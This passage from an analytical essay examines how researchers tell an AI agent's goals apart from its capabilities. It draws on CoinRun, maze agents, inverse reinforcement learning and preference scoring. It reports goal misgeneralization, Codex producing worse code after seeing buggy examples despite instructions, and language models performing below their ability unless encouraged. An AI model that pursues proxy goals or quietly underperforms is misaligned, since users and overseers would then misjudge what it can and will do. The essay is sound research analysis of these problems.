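The type of training also doesn't settle whether tuning created a capability or drew out one the model already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good demonstrations can give a model behaviours it would not have produced on its own, while reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only make existing behaviours more common.

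### What the tuning repaired

Even when tuning clearly reveals an old skill, the obstacle it removed may not have been a wrong goal. When the coin is in cell 2 of the corridor, the four agents that walk to cell 7 each need a different repair.

| Agent | Smallest repair that gets it to the coin | What changes | Result under Shah and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken coin-seeker | Correct where it thinks the coin is | A belief | Goal misgeneralization |
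| Cell-7 seeker | Make the coin its target | A goal | Goal misgeneralization |
| Bad planner | Make its search consider moves to the left | Planning | Goal misgeneralization, if the repair is quick |
| Right-mover | Teach it to find the coin and stop there | A new skill | Probably capability misgeneralization |

The mistaken coin-seeker already has the intended goal, but it still meets all three conditions because it could quickly learn to fetch the coin and is perfect at reaching cell 7. The definition avoids circularity, but it now separates failures that are easy to repair from those that are not. This may suit an engineer who has to repair them. It is less useful for predicting what the agent will do if nobody intervenes, since a coin-seeker may correct its own mistake.

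The result also depends on how the agent is built. A cell-7 seeker needs one change if it stores a single target, but six changes out of seven if it stores a separate direction for every cell, which is hardly quicker than starting again. The two agents behave identically, so tuning reveals a difference that an observer could not find by watching them.

The flight assistant has the same ambiguity between belief and goal. Its weights could represent its own goal or its belief about what Alice wants, and resetting them would fix the bookings in either case.

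Chen and colleagues count a model as misaligned only if it can do what the user wants and can also tell when the user wants it. The second condition is meant to exclude misunderstandings. They gave Codex 158 programming problems, some preceded by three correct solutions to other problems and some by three solutions with subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions, even when instructed to write correct code, and the gap was wider for larger models. But they assumed, without testing, that fine-tuning could easily teach Codex to detect the instruction. A model that could learn to recognise what a user wants may still have failed to recognise it at the time, like the mistaken coin-seeker, which could learn where the coin is.

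They also considered whether the buggy examples had confused the model, which would make this a capability failure. They thought this unlikely because Codex had seen plenty of poor code in training.

### Testing one skill at a time

An experimenter can avoid tuning by checking an agent's component skills. For each of their examples, Shah and colleagues list such skills, including dodging monsters, chopping trees at a given speed and moving through the environment. For CoinRun, the obvious ones are running and jumping.

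Each of these skills needs its own goal, because we can't judge a jump until someone specifies what it should clear. Observers agree more easily on small goals than on large ones, and hardly anyone would dispute that a jump over lava should end on the far side. This makes the circularity less of a problem but doesn't remove it. The skills together must also be enough for the intended task, and an agent can run and jump well without being able to locate a coin.

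Chen and colleagues suggest inferring a skill from success at another task that requires it. Reaching the end of a CoinRun level requires getting past obstacles, so success there is good evidence that the agent can jump. The inference is weaker for skills that an observer can't see, such as recognising a coin, because a network might produce the same behaviour in another way.

Under Mikulik's note, William_S proposed counting the training steps a new system needs to match the old one on an inferred reward. This resembles quick tuning, but for the cell-7 seeker, William_S's count measures how hard it is to learn to reach cell 7. Quick tuning compares how long the old agent and a new one take to learn to fetch the coin. It doesn't need an inferred reward, so it avoids the circularity that William_S's count reintroduces.

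Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, make capability depend on something like a goal. Roughly, they hold that a model can do X if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries", and that it is trying when being directed at X best explains its output. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer is correct, but it would stay the same if the user changed 23 to 24. The model isn't trying to add, so an evaluator should discard the answer. In CoinRun, this rule would discard every run in which the agent was not trying to get the coin, which might leave none to score.

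Combining this account with Shah and colleagues' would make the definitions circular again, with goals defined by capabilities and capabilities by what the model is trying to do. The circularity is milder than before, because Harding and Sharadin judge trying by how the output responds to changes in the input, and a model can try and fail. They also identify a language model by its architecture and parameters, so by their convention fine-tuning produces a different model, and its success is only indirect evidence about the original. Rewording the prompt avoids this problem because it leaves the parameters unchanged.

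### Abilities that models leave unused

Everitt and colleagues' study shows how much an experimenter can learn about language models' capabilities by using smaller tasks instead of tuning. In early 2025, they tested eight models, each 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 cm high, and measurements were typically off by 10% of a block's height. For a 10 cm block, a single measurement would be off by about 1 cm and the average of four by about 0.5 cm, so repeated measurements would help a model build the tallest tower.

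In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or actually build such towers. At each step of building, a random action had a 20% chance of replacing the one the model chose, and an irrelevant Wikipedia passage had a 20% chance of appearing. A final task combined building with measuring. Everitt and colleagues separately tested how well each model could think of arrangements, work out their heights, pick the best one and build a specified one. They used 10,000 simulations per task to estimate what each model could achieve.

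Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to their estimated ability. Neither built the two towers perfectly, but both built about as well in the larger task as when they only had to build. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. They therefore received lower scores for goal-directedness, a difference that measuring performance alone would have missed.

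The gap might have come from the longer conversations that larger tasks require. To check, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the smaller tasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the larger task, so length did not fully explain the gap. Another possible explanation was that the models did not know how to combine their abilities. In the logs, however, they nearly always had the right approach, though some needed a nudge to look beyond the first arrangement they thought of.

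Everitt and colleagues also tried something close to quick tuning. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its estimated ability, so an experimenter who tried only that prompt would have underestimated it. Because low effort can look like low ability, a failed attempt at tuning is much weaker evidence about a capability than a successful one.

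Small tasks are harder to set for an agent that takes no instructions. A flat CoinRun level containing only a coin two steps to the left would isolate the ability to locate coins. But if the agent ran right, the experimenter would not know whether it had failed to find the coin or had not been looking for it.

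## Watching the agent in more situations

Agents with different goals may act alike in one level and differently in another, so each new level should narrow down the goals that fit an agent's behaviour. This only works if the agent has the same goal in every level. Each new level is also another distribution shift, in which the agent may fail in a new way.

### Through the end wall

When Langosco and colleagues made CoinRun's end wall permeable, the agent always ran through it, which suggests a goal of "move right" rather than "move to the wall". But in a typical run, the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimate at about step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually was in training. An agent acting on those estimates would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the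 actor learned to move right and the critic learned to assign high value to the wall, so the agent follows a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

The test favours "move right" only if the agent can stop. Every successful training level ended when the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so it never had to stop there. An agent that wanted to be at the wall but had never learned to stand still would also run through it. The agent never turned back, which counts against this explanation, but it probably had little practice at doing so because its levels all ran from left to right.

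### Yellow gems and red lines

The maze agent trained on a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Langosco and colleagues excluded the cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. An agent with no preference would have chosen the gem about half the time, so something about the gem attracted this agent. The test doesn't show whether the agent valued yellow, or whether it even registered the red line as an alternative.

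Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, followed this up with more than 1,000 agents and more than 10 million episodes in a simplified version of the maze. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal object through one colour channel. A digital image stores each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a network that detected its goal through the green channel would find the yellow gem but might barely detect the red line. An observer who assumed that the network detected both objects would wrongly conclude that it preferred the gem.

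Ramanauskas and Şimşek describe the choice of channel as arbitrary. Repeating the training with a different random seed (the number that sets the random choices made during training) could change what the agents preferred. Langosco and colleagues had reported consistent behaviour across several seeds, but a thousand agents are much better evidence on this point, even in a simpler maze. Testing one agent more times would not have revealed this variation.

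Some proxies survive larger changes to the training. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and the agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner. The corner was now an imperfect guide to the cheese, but these agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

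### An experimenter who can change anything

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) worked out how much an experimenter could learn about an agent's reward function if there were no practical limits on testing. Their experimenter can choose the probability that any action leads from any state to any other, and sees what the agent would do in every state.

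Even this experimenter cannot distinguish a reward function R from αR + c, where α is a positive number and c is any constant, because the two produce the same behaviour in every environment. Amin and Singh treat this as a choice of units, like counting in dollars or cents. A constant reward, which makes every action equally good, also fits any behaviour whatever. But if the agent's reward isn't constant, the experimenter can recover everything else about it to any desired accuracy:

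1. Put the states in pairs. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the paired state, so its choice shows which of the two it values at least as much. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same method finds the worst.
2. Give the best state the value 1 and the worst the value 0. In every other state s, offer the agent a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Adjust α until the agent is indifferent. Then R(s) = 1 − α.

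The number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. If a state of the corridor consists of the agent's cell and the coin's cell, there are 49 states, and fewer than 20 experiments would measure every value to within 0.01.

The gambles in step 2 resemble those in Ramsey's procedure, but Ramsey had to measure the agent's degrees of belief, whereas Amin and Singh assume that the agent knows the true probabilities. The full list of conditions is long:

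- The agent behaves optimally in every environment.
- The agent and the experimenter both know what each action does in each environment.
- The agent has one reward function throughout, and it depends only on the state.
- The states and actions are finite in number and stay the same across environments.

Assuming that the agent behaves optimally is the strongest form of interpretive charity, and assuming that it knows what each action does is the true-belief assumption. Both assumptions matter even in a single comparison. Suppose the coin is in cell 2, and the experimenter rewires the corridor so that pressing "right" moves the agent from cell 2 to cell 7 or from cell 7 to cell 2, while pressing "left" in either cell keeps it where it is.

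| Agent | In cell 2 | In cell 7 | What the experimenter infers | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell-7 seeker | Right | Left | Cell 7 is better | Yes |
| Mistaken coin-seeker | Right | Left | Cell 7 is better | No |
| Bad planner | Right | Right | The cells are equally good | No |
| Right-mover | Right | Right | The cells are equally good | Yes, since it has no goal |
| Cell-7 seeker that doesn't know about the rewiring | Right | Right | The cells are equally good | No |

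The bad planner presses "right" in cell 2 because it accepts the first route it finds, and pressing "right" twice would bring it back to the coin. The experiment separates the cell-7 seeker from the right-mover, which no walk along the ordinary corridor from cell 4 could do. But it works only if the cell-7 seeker understands the new buttons, and a network trained in the ordinary corridor could not have learned about them.

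The choice of states also limits which goals the experimenter can find. If the experimenter recorded only which cell the agent was in, no fixed reward function could describe the goal of getting the coin, because the coin moves.

Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic for an experimenter to control the environment completely, so they also studied one who can only build walls in a grid. In their example, an agent takes the shortest path to square x from everywhere. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little and pass through it when doing so doesn't lengthen its path to x. The experimenter can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, it must value y. With a discount factor of 0.8 and no other rewards, it must value y at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, as much as x.

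They then simulated agents in 10-by-10 grids with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. When an experimenter saw the agent's whole policy in only one grid, the largest error in estimating any square's worth still averaged more than 5, even with the best combination of grid and method they tried. Someone testing a game-playing agent could realistically vary the walls, but the simulated agents were built to act optimally.

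### Goals that hold only in some environments

The discussion under *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* used Amin and Singh's result to define an agent's goal. Harris first defined the agent's inner goal as whatever goal it would reveal across every physically possible environment. On that basis, he objected that an agent that does badly at X may never have cared about X.

Another participant objected that nobody can separate an agent from its surroundings and put the same agent into arbitrary others. They suggested defining its goal over a limited set of environments instead. Harris replied that reinforcement learning already separates a policy from its environment, and that Amin and Singh's experimenter can recover a reward from the policies alone. He acknowledged that their proof assumes optimal behaviour and a fixed, finite set of states and actions.

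Harris later reversed his definitions. He had assumed that an agent never acts against its inner goal, but people often do. Someone who wants above all to be happy may still do things that make them less happy. If an experimenter ran every possible test on such an agent, perhaps only a constant reward would fit all the results. The agent might then have no coherent goal in any environment, or it might pursue one goal coherently in some environments and a different one in others. Harris concluded that nobody should speak of "the" inner goal of an agent without saying which environments it applies to. To look for such a goal, an experimenter would run every test in a stated set and check whether anything other than a constant reward fits the results.

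On this view, the descriptions of the CoinRun agent need not conflict. "Reach the right-hand end" and "move right" both fit its behaviour in levels with solid walls, but only "move right" still fits when levels with permeable walls are included.

Tying goals to a set of environments also changes what it means to retain a capability. If a single non-constant reward fits the agent's behaviour in both the training situations and the new ones, the observer can attribute one goal throughout and say that the agent remained competent at it. But under Amin and Singh's conditions, a reward fits only if the agent's behaviour is optimal for it, so the observer already assumed that the agent remained competent when attributing the goal.

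If no such reward fits both sets, one goal may fit the training situations and another may fit the new ones. The observer can then say that the agent used to be good at getting the coin and is now good at reaching cell 7, but can't compare the agent's competence before and after by a single goal. Whether the agent has kept a capability depends on which skills the two tasks share, which someone has to name and test.

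Someone also has to choose the set of environments. Many goals fit the agent's behavior in a small set, while only the constant reward may fit in a very large one. One participant in the discussion doubted that any chosen set would include the change that turned out to matter in the real world.

### Predicting behaviour without naming a goal

Rohin Shah favoured the approach known in the forum discussion as generalization-focused, which avoids much of this difficulty. It divides the problem into getting the right behaviour in training and ensuring the system behaves acceptably everywhere else. In CoinRun, a researcher would try to predict whether the agent will collect a coin in a new place, without having to decide whether a failure means it has a different goal.

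This removes the circularity from the prediction, but researchers who take this approach still want to distinguish competent failures from incompetent ones, because competent failures could do more harm. They treat the two as ends of a spectrum. "Acceptable" also needs a definition. When another participant asked Shah how he would define it without referring to what a system intends, he said he did not expect to and was happy for it to mean "trying to do what we want". An observer would then still have to judge whether the system is trying to do the intended thing, but would no longer have to identify the other goal it may have, the R′ in Langosco and colleagues' definition.

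Shah saw another advantage in being able to require acceptable behaviour only on inputs that are reasonably likely to occur. An inner goal, as usually understood, has to apply to every input. His standard therefore also depends on a set of situations, but the set is based on where people expect to use the system.

### Scoring 24 objects in 276 mazes

In May 2026, Brown and Young scored possible goals to try to predict what agents will do in unfamiliar mazes, based on how the agents were trained. Their 108 agents trained on objects in three colours and four shapes, for 3 million steps on each object. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step.

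For the tests, they added another colour and two more shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Brown and Young recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. The score V that they gave each object determines the probability of choosing A over B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

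This is the Elo formula used to rate chess players. Scores fitted to some pairs predicted most of the others, which is direct evidence that an agent's preferences persist from one test to the next, as all such testing assumes. The success rate of nearly 90% excludes pairs where the agent preferred one object over the other by less than 10 percentage points.

Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the gem and the line. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned to value the other feature of the second object less.

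Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. In this model, training raises the value of the training object until the agent pursues it reliably. In a simplified version, all features start at 0, are equally easy to learn, and share any increase equally. Training stops when the object's value reaches 1.

| Feature | Trained on red diamond | Then trained on red cross | Trained on red cross only |
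|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When the second stage begins, the red cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so training adds only 0.25 to each of its features. After this training, the agent in this version values the red diamond at 1.25 and the red cross at 1, so it prefers the object from its earlier training.

The full model fits 57 parameters to 298 agents, some of which trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. It predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of the clear cases, versus 77.28% for a version that used only the last stage of training. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, at 87.10%, so the order mattered much less than which objects the agent had trained on. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the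 choices of agents with two stages far better than chance.

Watching the agent in more situations partly avoids the circularity. An observer could predict an agent's goal from its training history before watching it in a new maze, and the agent could then fail to pursue that goal competently.

The separation between competence and goals is less complete. Brown and Young treat "neither object" as a third option with a score of 0. Suppose an agent reaches A in 60 episodes, B in 20 and neither in 20. A scores 191 and B scores 0. A second agent often gets lost and reaches A in 15 episodes, B in 5 and neither in 80. Its scores are −291 for A and −482 for B. The gap between A and B is 191 for both agents, so getting lost doesn't affect the relative preference. But an excellent navigator that seldom wanted either object would get the same low scores as the second agent.

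The predictive model has a separate number for how effectively agents pursue the objects they train on, but all 298 agents share that number, so it cannot show that a particular agent lost its skill in a particular maze.

The measure also presupposes a list of goals, which are the 24 objects and the option of pursuing neither. An agent that always went to the upper right corner would reach whatever objects lay in its way, so it would seem to have weak preferences or none. Even a strong preference for one object could reflect what the agent can detect, as with the colour channel that Ramanauskas and Şimşek identified. Brown and Young used one seed for each agent. They argue that their many similar training histories serve much the same purpose as repeated seeds. This is reasonable for the overall patterns but gives little assurance about any one agent.

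### What more tests can separate in the corridor

Three further tests would distinguish most of the agents that walk from cell 4 to cell 7 when the coin is in cell 2. The coin stays in cell 2 throughout.

| Test | Mistaken coin-seeker | Cell-7 seeker | Bad planner | Right-mover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start in cell 7 | Stays, at least until it notices there is no coin | Stays | Walks to the coin | Stays, pressing against the wall |
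| Add cells 8 and 9 on the right, and start in cell 4 | Stops in cell 7 | Stops in cell 7 | Walks to cell 9 | Walks to cell 9 |
| Make the coin much more visible, and start in cell 4 | Walks to the coin if this corrects its belief | Walks to cell 7 | Walks to cell 7 | Walks to cell 7 |

Starting the agent in cell 7 exposes the bad planner, because it can't accept a route to the right when there is none, so it has to consider going left. Adding cells separates the right-mover from the cell-7 seeker, much as the permeable wall did in CoinRun. But it would not separate the right-mover from an agent whose goal is the end of the corridor, wherever that is, since both would walk to cell 9.

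Making the coin more visible identifies a mistaken coin-seeker only if its belief about the coin's location responds to evidence. A coin-seeker that always acts as though the coin is in cell 7 behaves exactly like the cell-7 seeker in every test, including any that Amin and Singh's experimenter could devise. An observer could distinguish the two only by examining their networks, and only if there is a difference to find.

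These tests are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that even a complete policy fits many combinations of goal and planner. The table is limited to four agents with specified ways of planning, and it assumes that their goals and flaws stay the same between tests. An agent with a more unusual planner could match any column in the table while having a different goal.
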